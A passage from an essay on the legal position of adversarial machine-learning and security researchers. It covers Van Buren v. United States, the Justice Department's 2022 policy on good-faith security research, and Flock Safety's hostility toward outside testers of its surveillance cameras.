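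*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* predicted that the US Supreme Court would read the Act narrowly, and argued that this would improve security in the long run. The Court did so in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people who are entitled to access information don't break one of the Act's main provisions merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Testers still aren't fully protected, because a company can close their accounts or sue over a breach of its terms, and the department's policy doesn't cover people who aim to cause damage, such as the makers of Poison Fountain.

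People who test a company's products without permission can also expect hostility. Have I Been Flocked's *Trust Me, Bro* quotes Flock as saying that the claim to have hacked 80,000 cameras "tells you all you need to know about the credibility" of the people who made it. Flock also blocked IPVM from buying its products, so it is hard to see how an outside tester could examine them with its approval. Jordan (2025), in *A Response To Flock Safety's Comments and Proposal For Permitted Research*, asked for an agreed way to do such research. That would suit someone who wants the cameras repaired, but it would be little use to a protester who has found a way past them and wants it to keep working.
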